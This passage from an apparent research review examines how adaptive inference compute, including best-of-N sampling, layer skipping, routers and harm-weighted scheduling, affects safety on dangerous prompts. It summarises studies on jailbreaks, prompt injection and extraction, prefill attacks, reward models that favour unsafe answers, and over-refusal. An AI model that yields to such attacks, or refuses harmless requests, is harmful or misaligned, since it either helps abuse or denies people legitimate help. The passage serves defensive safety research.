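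Tuning on averages can also hide failures on rare, dangerous prompts. AdaBoN's only tunable setting is the pilot's share of the budget, which Raman and colleagues judge by the median batch win rate. If one prompt in a hundred is dangerous, only about 5% of five-prompt batches contain one, or two or three of the 50 test batches. Losing all of them would barely change the median. But for the dose question, reducing the pilot's share from 80% to 60% would raise the chance that the pilot misses the safe answer from 0.381 to 0.485.

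Tuning can fail on unfamiliar dangers, as an experiment on choosing between models shows. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) picked the model with the lowest average harm on one set of safety prompts, then compared it with the best choice in hindsight on another set. When they split the prompts at random, the chosen model's rate of harmful answers was 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points higher than the best choice's. When the first set lacked whole categories of prompts, the difference was 4.5 to 11.3 points. These figures do not apply to AdaBoN, because it divides samples rather than choosing a model, and because a missing category is an extreme case of a rare one.

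### How much one prompt can lose under AdaBoN

Raman and colleagues also checked whether gains in the batch total came at the expense of individual prompts. For each batch, they measured how often AdaBoN's best answer to a prompt scored at least as high as the one from equal division, averaged over the five prompts. On AlpacaEval, the median across batches was 0.51 or 0.52 for all twelve pairs of models. Equal division would score about 0.50 against a fresh run of itself, or slightly more with ties. So AdaBoN does no worse than equal division on the average prompt, which is evidence against it improving totals through large sacrifices on some prompts.

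The large pilot helps to explain this. It acts as a floor, much as the burn-in phase does in an adaptive clinical trial, because every prompt is sure of three-quarters of its equal share. If answers are either safe or unsafe, the most a prompt can lose compared with equal division is

(1 − p)⁹⁰ − (1 − p)¹²⁰.

This difference peaks at 10.5 percentage points when p is about 1%, so the dose example is almost the worst case. The difference is 0.8 points when p is 5% and 2.7 points when p is 0.1%. If the pilot used only a tenth of the budget, the largest difference would be about 70 points. Methods that predict gains from the prompt alone need no pilot, so they lack the protection it provides unless the operator sets a minimum amount of compute for each prompt.

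The per-prompt average still can't show what happens to rare, severe prompts. An average of 0.51 could mean a rate of 0.51 on every prompt in a batch, or 0.53 on four emails and 0.43 on the dose question. If one prompt in a hundred were dangerous and AdaBoN lost on it every time, the overall average would fall by only about 0.005, which rounding to two decimals could hide. The measure also counts an unsafe answer as a win if it scores higher than another unsafe answer. Raman and colleagues report it only for AlpacaEval's general instructions, not for the prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF.

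### SafeDepth and the safety cost of skipped layers

Researchers have measured a loss of safety under another kind of adaptive computation. Some systems save computation by skipping some of a language model's layers for some tokens. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, October 2026) compares one such system, FlexiDepth, with a version that Li and Harris also trained for safety. The table shows results on WildJailbreak, a dataset that includes harmful requests written to get around a model's safeguards.

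| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Unsafe responses | Computation (trillions of operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 8.33% | 3.97 |
| FlexiDepth, built for efficiency | 41.67% | 7.07 |
| SafeDepth, trained for efficiency and safety | 30.21% | 5.34 |

SafeDepth was safer than FlexiDepth and used 24.5% less computation. Both were far less safe than the unmodified model, which also used the least computation on these prompts. Although the unmodified model ran every layer, its answers were much shorter, averaging 123 tokens compared with 252 for SafeDepth and 358 for FlexiDepth. On school mathematics problems, where answer lengths were closer, SafeDepth used 29.7% less computation than the unmodified model.

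Li and Harris also compare SafeDepth before and after safety training, which gives a better idea of what that training achieved. After a first training stage that aimed only to reduce computation and preserve answer quality, 46.80% of SafeDepth's responses were unsafe. A second stage with safety feedback reduced this to 30.21% and added about 5% to the computation. An operator would have seen little sign of the problem in scores on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, where FlexiDepth scored 65.5% and the unmodified model 67.0%.

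Skipping layers changes the calculation behind an answer and can make each answer more likely to be unsafe. When a prompt gets fewer samples, each answer is as likely to be safe as before, but there are fewer chances to find a safe one. SafeDepth is therefore not evidence that AdaBoN gives dangerous prompts too few samples, but it does show that a system designed for efficiency can become much less safe while its ordinary test scores barely change.

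Li and Harris found similar problems in Plan-and-Budget and ARM, two systems that adjust how much a model reasons. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, Plan-and-Budget raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.6% to 21.3%, and ARM raised it from 38.7% to 89.8%. These tests compared whole systems, so they don't show how much of the increase came from the way each one budgets its reasoning.

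### The missing measurement by severity

No study has measured how often a reward-gain rule gives too little compute to prompts at each level of severity. Such a study would group prompts by severity and record how much compute each group received and how often the answers were bad.

The closest evidence on dangerous prompts comes from routers, which send each prompt to either a weaker or a stronger model. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) tested several routers trained on human preferences to predict when the stronger model was likely to give the better answer. Some sent nearly all simple sums to the stronger model and most harmful requests to the weaker one, which was much easier to manipulate into answering them. This resembles starvation, but the study did not grade the requests by severity, and its models are now old.

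He and colleagues graded 300 software tasks by severity and could send a quarter of them to stronger systems. Three ways of choosing that quarter had almost the same overall accuracy but very different results on the 44 most consequential tasks.

| How the rule chose tasks for stronger systems | Overall accuracy | Success on the most consequential tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 18.0% | 19.4% |
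| By predicted difficulty | 18.1% | 29.0% |
| By predicted consequence | 18.4% | 51.1% |

An operator who looked only at overall accuracy would have had almost no reason to prefer one rule over another. None of the rules ranked tasks by gain alone, so the experiment doesn't show how the reward-gain rule would have done. Since consequence and gain were nearly uncorrelated, a rule with accurate estimates of gain would probably have upgraded about a quarter of the most consequential tasks. These would have been the ones where upgrading helped most, so the rule should have beaten random choice on the most consequential tasks. But He and colleagues could not reliably predict gain from the task descriptions, and a rule that had to do so might have done no better than chance.

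## How allocation by estimated harm works

The reward-gain rule counts every bad answer as one failure. He and colleagues instead count each failure in proportion to its harm weight. If wₓ is the harm weight of task x and T(x) is the level of compute the task receives, they choose the levels that minimise

Σₓ wₓ [1 − P(correct | x, T(x))],

while keeping the total cost of all the levels within a budget B. With equal weights, this is the same as maximising the expected number of correct answers, so the reward-gain rule is a special case.

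### Why the best ranking multiplies harm by gain

Suppose there are two levels of compute, low and high, and moving task x from low to high raises its chance of success by Δₓ. The upgrade lowers the weighted sum by wₓΔₓ and does not affect any other task. If every upgrade uses the same amount of compute, the budget covers a fixed number of them, m. The best choice is then the m tasks with the largest products wₓΔₓ. Any other choice leaves out a task with a larger product than one it includes, and swapping those two would reduce the expected harm without using more compute.

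The result depends on every upgrade using the same amount of compute. If the amounts differ, ranking upgrades by their product divided by the compute they use can miss the best choice when upgrades can't be applied in part. Suppose the budget is 10 units of compute. One upgrade uses 6 units and reduces the weighted sum by 0.66, and two others use 5 units each and reduce it by 0.50 each. The first gives the largest reduction per unit, but choosing it leaves 4 units, too few for either of the others. Choosing the other two instead would reduce the sum by 1.00.

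The result also extends to drawing answers one at a time. A harm weight multiplies all of a prompt's gains by the same number, so gains that shrink with each draw still shrink, and a greedy rule like AdaBoN's is still optimal given the true gains. But the gain has to be a change in the probability of the harmful failure. If an operator multiplied the harm weight by an increase in reward, a dose question could get extra compute because more draws would improve the answer's layout.

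### Three severity classes and a prediction made in advance

He and colleagues tested their approach on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark in which a system must fix a real software problem reported on GitHub. They sorted the tasks by the harm a wrong fix could do if someone deployed it.

| Class and weight | Typical failure | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Errors in formatting, documentation or log messages | 60 |
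| 1 | Wrong return values, crashes in unusual cases, other contained faults | 196 |
| 2 | Silent data corruption, security bypass, irreversible deletion | 44 |

They describe the weight of 0 as a reference level, not a judgement that such failures are harmless. But in the formula, a task with zero weight never justifies an upgrade.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, assigned the reference classes using each report and its correct fix. An operator doesn't have the fix when deciding how much compute to use, so the scheduler uses a separate prediction that the same model made from the report's text and any file names it mentioned.

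Some reasoning models already produce more reasoning on severe tasks, but the effect is weak. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 20.5% more reasoning on class 2 tasks than on class 0 tasks, and o4-mini produced 31.4% more. Qwen3-8B showed no relationship between severity and reasoning length.

### Why the scheduler leaves out gain

He and colleagues left gain out of their scheduler because neither of their methods could predict it from the text of a task. They first asked two language models to forecast how likely a basic agent and a frontier agent were to solve each problem. These forecasts correlated with the actual results at up to 0.39, but the difference between them, which is the predicted gain, correlated with the actual gain at only −0.07 to +0.05. Subtracting the forecasts makes prediction harder because it cancels out anything that makes a task look easy for both agents but leaves the errors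 in each forecast. The second method, a statistical model trained on the text of the reports, did little better, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.13 on two sets of tasks.

In mathematics, there is a similar gap between predicting failure and predicting gain. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 4,181 competition problems through four procedures, ranging from a single attempt to a discussion among several agents that used about 34 times as many tokens. After its single attempt, the model estimated its chance of being right. When a problem it got right was paired with one it got wrong, the estimate was lower for the one it got wrong 88% of the time. The estimate was poor at identifying problems that only the discussion would solve, with an average precision of 0.10, compared with about 0.04 for guessing.

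Damani and colleagues predicted gain well enough to save compute in mathematics and programming, but their task was easier in two ways. They could use the language model's internal state, and they predicted the value of drawing more samples from one model, whereas He and colleagues compared two groups of different systems. Even in software repair, after a failed first attempt, an automatic checker's score had a correlation of 0.21 to 0.23 with whether a later attempt would succeed. Gain may therefore be easier to estimate from pilot samples than from the text of a task.

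### Results on software repair

For the main experiment, He and colleagues used recorded results from 16 public systems. The four weakest served as the cheap level and the four strongest as the premium level, and each rule could upgrade 75 of the 300 tasks. On class 2 tasks, the cheap systems succeeded 7% of the time and the premium systems 59%. Weighted loss in the table is the total weight of the failed tasks, which would be 284 if every task failed.

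| How the rule chose 75 tasks | Weighted loss | Success on class 2 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 231.2 | 19.4% | 18.0% |
| Predicted difficulty | 224.0 | 29.0% | 18.1% |
| Predicted harm | 209.8 | 51.1% | 18.4% |
| Reference harm class | 205.8 | 58.5% | 18.7% |
| Predicted harm × observed gain | 186.0 | 50.6% | 27.4% |

Since severity and gain are almost uncorrelated, ranking by severity selects tasks with roughly average gains. It therefore solves about as many tasks as random choice, but more of the solved tasks are severe.

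The paper's headline figure, a 21.8% reduction in weighted loss, is less informative. It compares predicted harm with a rule that upgraded the hardest tasks, measured by how often the 16 systems had solved them. There were 76 tasks that no system solved, so that rule used all 75 upgrades on tasks that even the premium systems failed. Its loss of 268.3 is therefore the same as with no upgrades. Compared with random choice, predicted harm reduced the loss by 9.3%, but that figure also depends on the weights. It is 5.7% with weights of 1, 2 and 3, and 18.7% with weights of 0, 1 and 5.

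Adding gain reduced the loss much further but did not raise success on class 2, where the harm-only rule left little room for improvement. With 75 upgrades for 44 severe tasks, a rule that knew the reference classes could upgrade all 44, and its 58.5% success rate on them is the premium systems' own rate. The predictor came close, placing 39 of the 44 in its top class. Knowing the gain lets the operator skip severe tasks that the premium systems would fail anyway and use those upgrades on class 1 tasks. The losses and success rates in the table imply that the number of class 1 tasks solved rose from about 29 to about 53.

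Multiplying harm by gain can lower success on severe tasks. If an upgrade raises the chance of success by 0.25 on a class 2 task and by 0.75 on a class 1 task, the products are 0.50 and 0.75, so the class 1 task gets the upgrade. This explains why adding observed gain to the reference classes lowered class 2 success from 58.5% to 55.1% while reducing the weighted loss.

The experiment did not include a reward-gain rule. One that ranked tasks by the same observed gains would have solved at least as many tasks overall as any rule that also considered harm, and the best such rule solved 27.8%. So harm-only allocation matches random choice on overall accuracy, but scores at least nine percentage points lower than a perfectly informed reward-gain rule would. Operators lack perfect information, and using the same results to choose tasks and to score the choice makes gain look more useful than it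 would be in practice.

### The same test with one model

In the main experiment, an upgrade meant switching to a stronger system. He and colleagues also ran a version closer to best-of-N, in which one Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent made either one attempt or eight at each of 127 tasks. Eight attempts raised the share of tasks solved from 14.2% to 37.0%. Allocating by predicted harm alone gave a weighted loss of 83.0, which was 9.7% lower than the 91.9 from random choice. That reduction was close to the one in the main experiment. Allocating by predicted harm multiplied by observed gain lowered the loss further, to 77.0.

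This version counts a task as solved if any of the eight attempts succeeds, but in real use something has to pick the successful one. The form of compute also mattered, since raising the same model's reasoning limit from about 1,000 tokens to 16,000 produced no consistent improvement.

Harm-based limits use less compute if attempts stop at the first success. He et al. allowed at most two attempts on tasks in the lowest predicted harm class and eight on the rest. The weighted loss matched that of allowing eight on every task, with 20% fewer attempts. The operator doesn't have to estimate the gain in advance, because each attempt shows whether another is necessary, but does need a good way to recognise success.

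### Where ranking by harm stops helping

Ranking by harm alone can replace ranking by harm times gain when harm varies much more than gain. If one failure is a hundred times as bad as another and the gains differ by a factor of three, harm determines the order. If the harms differ by a factor of two and the gains by a factor of ten, the gains usually determine it. He et al. found three sets of tasks where ranking by harm worked poorly.

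In BIRD, a model turns questions into database queries. Only three of the 150 questions belonged to the most severe class, so a harm ranking had little to distinguish, and its loss was within 2% of the loss from random choice. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, one of the stronger models scored slightly lower than the cheap one and another scored only 1.1 points higher, so it hardly mattered which questions they answered.

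A difficulty rule had an advantage on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Stronger models raised accuracy from 65.3% to 82.3%, and harder problems tended to gain more. He and colleagues then assigned the problems invented costs, unrelated to difficulty, and varied the ratio of the highest to the lowest. With equal costs, the harm rule's loss was 28.3% higher than the difficulty rule's. It was still 6.5% higher when the highest cost was ten times the lowest, but 3.2% lower when it was thirty times the lowest. Even then, the harm rule had the lower loss in only 62% of the runs.

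A live test gives operators reason not to treat the thirtyfold figure as a general threshold. It mixed 150 MATH problems with 150 FinQA questions and assigned stakes of $10,000, $1 million or $10 million. Although the stakes varied a thousandfold, the difficulty rule reduced losses by 32.7% relative to random choice and the harm rule by only 18.8%. However, this was a single run, and the harm rule used fewer premium calls.

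The advantage also shrank in a second test on software. On 140 database tasks from a related benchmark, allocating by predicted harm reduced weighted loss by 2.8% relative to random choice. A third of those tasks were in the most severe class, more than the available upgrades could cover, and many tasks that the predictor wrongly flagged competed for the same upgrades.

### How accurate the harm estimate is

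On SWE-bench Lite, the predictor caught 39 of the 44 severe (class 2) tasks, a recall of 0.89. It put the other five in class 1. Its precision on class 2 was 0.46, because 45 of the 84 tasks it put there did not belong. All 45 were class 1 tasks, so none were trivial.

Across the six sets of tasks that He and colleagues examined, the predictor put none of the 110 severe tasks in the lowest class, so with 95% confidence the true rate of such errors is below 2.7%. An operator could therefore upgrade every task outside the lowest class, but on SWE-bench Lite that would mean upgrading 242 of 300 tasks to protect the 44 severe ones.

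Recall for the most severe class was less reliable on other benchmarks. The predictor identified 45 of 47 severe database tasks, but only six of ten on FinQA and none of three on MATH. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the predictor on SWE-bench Lite lowered recall to 0.52, so a more capable model was no better at reproducing these labels.

The labels are a larger problem. The same small model produced both the predictions and the reference classes, so part of their agreement may come from that model's biases. When DeepSeek's model labelled the tasks with the same instructions, it put 54.7% in the most severe class, compared with 14.7% for Qwen. Cohen's kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Under DeepSeek's labels, predicted harm reduced weighted loss by 4.1% relative to random choice on SWE-bench Lite but did not reduce it on the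 database tasks. *SHARP* (2026), which measures social harms in the answers of 11 language models, found only moderate agreement among AI judges ranking prompts by severity.

Qwen's labels have some outside support. On 75 of the tasks, they agreed moderately with the majority view of three human annotators, at about 0.5 on the same scale. Software maintainers also copied fixes into older versions of their software more often when the labeled severity was higher, for 8.3% of class 0 tasks, 20.6% of class 1 tasks and 41.9% of class 2 tasks. Maintainers do this extra work when a bug matters to people who have not upgraded, so it is a reasonable sign of severity that involves no language model.

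Some disagreement is unavoidable because the harm of a failure depends on how the answer is used. He et al. asked two models to rate the same 100 tasks for a hobby project, an internal business tool, a payment service and an industrial control system. Ratings rose with the stakes, and the ranking of the tasks also changed. The quarters of tasks rated most severe for the hobby project and for the control system overlapped by only 36% under one model and 52% under the other. A chatbot usually has less information about how its answer will be used. A student revising for an exam and someone about to fill their mother's pill box might ask about lowering a tablet's dose in identical words.

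### When severe prompts are rare

Nearly 15% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks were in the top class. On a general chatbot, the most dangerous prompts are far rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania.

Suppose 0.1% of prompts are severe, and a detector catches 90% of them while raising a false alarm on 5% of the others. Out of 100,000 prompts, 100 are severe, and the detector flags 90 of them along with 4,995 of the other 99,900. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged prompts, or 1.8%, are severe.

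If each prompt normally receives one unit of compute and each flagged prompt receives ten, the 5,085 flagged prompts use 9 × 5,085 = 45,765 extra units. This raises total compute by 46% and amounts to about 508 extra units for each severe prompt the detector catches. The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Severe share of flagged prompts | Increase in total compute |
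|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 46% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 0.1% | 47.4% | 1.7% |

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) examines the lower two false-alarm rates for a system that screens for deception, and notes that acceptable precision depends on how burdensome the intervention is. Extra compute is a mild intervention because a user whose harmless question is flagged still gets a more careful answer, perhaps after a longer wait. A system that blocked flagged prompts would turn away 55 harmless users for each severe case it caught. A detector that is far too imprecise to justify blocking may therefore still be good enough for allocating compute.

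With a fixed budget, though, the extra units have to come from other prompts. If flagged prompts still get ten times as much as the rest, each unflagged prompt drops from 1 unit to 0.69 and each flagged one gets 6.9. The ten severe prompts that the detector missed therefore get 31% less compute than under equal division, which protects them without needing to identify them.

The predictor from the software experiment would do much worse than the detector in this example. It raised false alarms on 45 of the 256 tasks outside class 2, or 17.6%. With the same error rates at a prevalence of 0.1%, about 0.5% of flagged prompts would be severe and total compute would rise by about 159%. Adding a second detector to the original example to check only the flagged prompts could help. If its error rates matched the first detector's and their errors were independent, the severe share of flagged prompts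 would rise from 1.8% to about 24% and the extra compute would fall to 3%, but the two together would miss 19 severe prompts instead of ten. Independence is also a strong assumption. In *SAGE*, a proposed design for AI safeguards, Eslamimehr (2026) warns that detectors built on the same training data or base model tend to fail together.

Operators already use harm to allocate compute despite these difficulties. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. The following month, OpenAI reported that it was rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models and acknowledged that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. Neither announcement gives the router's error rates.

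### Harms without an exchange rate

If the dose question has a harm weight of 10 and the email has a weight of 1, preventing ten bad emails counts as much as preventing one bad dose. One may object that no number of well-written emails makes up for poisoning someone. Raising the dose question's weight to 1,000 does not answer this objection, because it only changes how many emails count as much as one dose.

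Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose treating such harms separately. They divide failures into those with a defensible price, such as a refund paid in error, and those that people can only rank by severity, such as a serious clinical mistake. The operator maximises

U − λ (C + Σₖ pₖLₖ),

where U is the value of correctly completed requests, C is the cost of compute, retries and human review, pₖ is the probability of priced failure k, Lₖ is the damage it causes, and λ converts cost into units of value. Severe failures do not appear in this sum. Each kind has a maximum probability instead, and the operator may only choose among systems that stay within every limit. In the authors' words, a severe harm is "a budget to respect, not a cost to trade".

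Under this approach, the system would give dose questions compute until their rate of severe failure fell below the limit, then allocate the rest by comparing harm and gain on a common scale. A surge of emails could not push the dose questions back over the limit. But once they were safely below it, preventing another severe failure would earn no credit, whereas a harm weight always gives some credit for reducing harm.

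A limit does not entirely remove the exchange rate either. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) choose among sampled answers to be as helpful as possible while keeping average harm within a limit. They show that this amounts to scoring each answer by r − λc, where r is its helpfulness, c is its harmfulness and λ is a penalty they call "a shadow price for harmfulness" (not the λ in the previous formula). Since average harm falls as λ rises, a simple search finds the penalty that just meets the limit. The operator therefore chooses the average harm and accepts the penalty that follows, instead of choosing a harm weight and accepting whatever harm results. A limit is easier to defend to the people at risk, because they can be told how often severe failures may happen.

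A limit on the average failure rate can still allow frequent failures on dangerous requests. If 0.1% of requests are dangerous, a limit of one severe failure per 10,000 requests allows the system to fail on 10% of the dangerous ones. Abbas and colleagues partly address this by requiring the limits to hold within each affected group and for both low-value and high-value requests. They also argue that the operator should not set the limits alone, because looser limits make more products acceptable. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) goes further and gives each answer its own safety budget. The method tracks the remaining budget as the model writes and aims to keep practically every answer within it.

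RADE is a conceptual proposal with no experiments, but a simpler limit has worked in tests. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (2026) set a maximum error rate on multiple-choice questions and chose which ones to send to a model with extended thinking, which uses more compute. The method met the limit at every setting tested and used 12% to 19% less compute than a random mix of the two models with the same error rate. The tests counted all errors equally, and errors were common enough to measure. Severe failures are much harder to count. To show with 95% confidence that they happen less than once in 10,000 requests, an operator would need to check about 30,000 requests and find no severe failures.

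Sometimes no amount of compute will meet the limit, as with the dose question that leaves out the mother's kidney test result. Eslamimehr would then have the system take the least risky action available without changing the limit. For the dose question, that probably means asking for the test result or referring the family to a pharmacist, neither of which takes much compute.

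## Whether more compute makes a dangerous prompt safer

A large harm weight justifies extra compute only if the compute makes a harmful answer less likely. Extra compute helped in the software tests by He and colleagues, because stronger systems solved many more of the severe tasks. The evidence on safety is mixed. Longer reasoning helps models ignore instructions hidden in a document, but hardly changes how often they refuse harmful requests. Generating more answers can make the final answer worse.

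### Longer reasoning helps most when the rule is clear

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set limits on reasoning length ranging from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a model reached the limit, the software ended the reasoning and asked for the final answer. If a model stopped early, the software added "Wait," so that it would continue. The table gives examples of robustness, meaning the share of cases in which the model resisted the attack or refused the request.

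| Risk | Model | 100 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model is processing) | QwQ-32B | about 35% | about 75% |
| Prompt extraction (attempts to obtain a secret in the model's instructions) | QwQ-32B | about 60% | about 80% |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | about 70% | about 70% |

The other models also showed only small fluctuations on harmful requests. Wu and colleagues suggest that the difference from the injection tests comes from how clear the rule was. In the injection tests, the prompt told the model not to follow instructions in the data, and longer reasoning gave it more opportunity to notice and apply that rule, but whether a request is harmful is often a matter of interpretation.

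Six months earlier, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) had reported the same pattern in OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. On tasks with an unambiguous rule, such as solving a sum while ignoring an inserted message, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. On misuse prompts, an automated attacker that could reword the request kept succeeding within a few attempts at every level of compute. Many of these prompts asked for information with both harmless and harmful uses, so once the attacker had removed the stated bad intent, answering no longer clearly broke OpenAI's policy.

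Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to respond safely. The model must separate instructions from data, a safety rule must exist, the model must know the rule, and it must apply the rule to unfamiliar cases. They present their results as evidence that compute helps with the last condition.

Longer reasoning made some harmful requests harder to get past the model, but it didn't stop attackers. Forty human testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of compute without knowing which level they faced. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. Of the prompts that had succeeded at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

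Extra inference compute may help most in models that are already robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that compute helps more when an attacked input resembles the model's training data, and recommends training on attacked data so that later compute helps more. If that is right, an operator can't expect longer reasoning to compensate for poor training.

### When longer reasoning increases the risk

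The gains that Wu and colleagues measured hold only if no one but the model uses the reasoning. When they checked the reasoning itself for unsafe content, robustness fell as the reasoning got longer. On prompt injection, R1-Qwen-14B's robustness dropped from about 90% to below 20%. On harmful requests, the models' robustness fell by 20 to 40 percentage points.

Part of the explanation is simple probability. If each token has at least a probability p of introducing something harmful, the chance that it appears somewhere in L tokens is at least

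1 − (1 − p)^L.

When p is one in 10,000, this probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The damage depends on the attack. Leaked passwords and dangerous instructions do harm wherever the attacker can read them, but an injected command may do no harm if it appears in the model's reasoning and the model doesn't follow it.

Hiding the reasoning solves only part of the problem. Some models can call outside software while they reason, so a harmful action may happen before the final answer. In a simulation of such calls, Phi-4-reasoning's robustness to prompt injection fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. Contestants in a public competition also extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini.

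### Models often settle on refusal before they reason

More recent work suggests why longer reasoning changes so few refusals. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. A simple classifier could predict whether a model would refuse from its internal state at the first reasoning token, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. Once the model had written a fifth of its reasoning, different continuations nearly always led to the same decision.

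Turning reasoning on changed the usual decision for at most 30% of prompts, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Three models tended to comply more, so they refused fewer harmless requests but helped with more harmful ones. GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both, which would look like a safety gain on a test that used only harmful requests. Forcing the models to reason past their natural stopping point did not help either.

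Reasoning also seldom corrects an answer that has gone wrong. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) found that when a model's reasoning became harmful, its final answer tended to become more harmful too. In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026), turning on deep reasoning made Qwen3-8B more susceptible to adversarial prompts.

Results for larger models vary by family. *Safety Paradox* (2026) reports that more reasoning effort strongly protected GPT-5 and the GPT-OSS models against one type of attack, but had inconsistent or harmful effects on several other frontier models. An operator therefore has to measure the gain on the model it uses, especially because OpenAI and its competitors have released stronger models since GPT-5.

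### Searching for a safe answer

An operator can also use the compute to generate several answers and choose a safe one. *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 3 8B with an attack that supplies the opening words of a harmful answer. A small safety classifier, Llama Guard 3 1B, scored the candidates. The paper compared choosing among complete answers (best-of-N) with two methods that search while the model writes. Beam search keeps several partial answers and extends the most promising, and Monte Carlo tree search explores possible continuations as branches of a tree.

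Beam search and tree search do well on reasoning tasks, but they were worse than best-of-N at stopping attacks. With about 90 trillion operations per prompt, attacks succeeded about 50% of the time against best-of-N, 70% against beam search and 80% against tree search. Best-of-N calls the classifier once per finished answer, while the search methods call it for every continuation they consider. Raising the number of continuations in beam search from two to four lowered attack success from 78% to 56%, but took 2.6 times as much computation.

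Saffron-1 replaces the classifier with a model that scores every possible next token in a single call. Qiu and colleagues trained it on four million safety scores. They barred the search from choosing tokens missing from the training data, because the scores for those tokens would be unreliable. To save computation, they reused work when candidate responses began with the same text. The table shows attack success on two sets of harmful prompts, with the same compute budget for all four defences.

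| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Extra compute can make answers to harmful requests safer if a safety score guides the search, but the gain shrinks as the search grows. On HEx-PHI, keeping two partial answers instead of one lowered attack success by 8.5 percentage points, while going from 32 to 64 lowered it by only 4.6, to 33.6%. The models wrote at most 32 tokens in these tests, so it is unclear how well the method protects a full-length answer.

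### Why best-of-N can get worse with more draws

Each extra draw gives best-of-N another chance to find a good answer, but also another chance to find a bad one that the reward model overrates. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive a limit on how far the result can fall short of a good reference policy. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, it is

C/N + ε√N.

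C is larger when the model rarely produces the good answers, and ε is the reward model's typical error on the model's answers to that prompt. The first term falls as N grows and the second rises. The two terms give only an upper limit on the loss, but Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases the loss grows in proportion to ε√N. In their experiments on school mathematics, accuracy rose with N and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

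The number of draws that minimises the expression grows with (C/ε)^(2/3), so a prompt should get more draws when good answers are rare and fewer when the reward model judges its answers inaccurately. Both conditions may well hold for a difficult dose question, and they would then push the number of draws in opposite directions.

Suppose, as before, that 1% of answers to the dose question are safe. A few unsafe answers now look so authoritative that the reward model scores them above the safe ones. Best-of-N returns a safe answer only if it draws at least one safe answer and none of the overrated ones. If a fraction q of answers is overrated, the chance of this is

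(1 − q)^N − (0.99 − q)^N.

| Draws | Chance of a safe answer if 0.1% are overrated | Chance if 0.5% are overrated |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 54% | 38% |
| 120 | 62% | 38% |
| 240 | 72% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1% |

If AdaBoN gave the dose question all the spare draws, so that it had 240 instead of 120, the result would improve in the middle column and worsen in the right-hand one. Huang and colleagues warn that an operator may have no way to know when more draws start to make results worse, especially for a single prompt. AdaBoN's estimates would not show the decline, because the best score so far cannot fall. Harm weighting adds to the danger because it gives the most draws to the prompts where a wrong choice does the most damage.

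A safety filter does not remove the problem. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 714 adversarial prompts. They discarded the answers that Llama Guard classified as unsafe and used a reward model to choose one of the rest. They then used a separate classifier to check whether the chosen answer was safe.

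| Reward model | Unsafe choices with one draw | Unsafe choices with 256 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% |

Both rows used the same answers and the same filter, so the difference comes from the reward model. With 256 draws, only 1.6% of cases had no safe answer left after filtering. Most failures happened because an unsafe answer outscored a safe one, which occurred in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. An operator can run this kind of test before giving dangerous prompts more draws, to check whether the extra draws raise or lower the failure rate.

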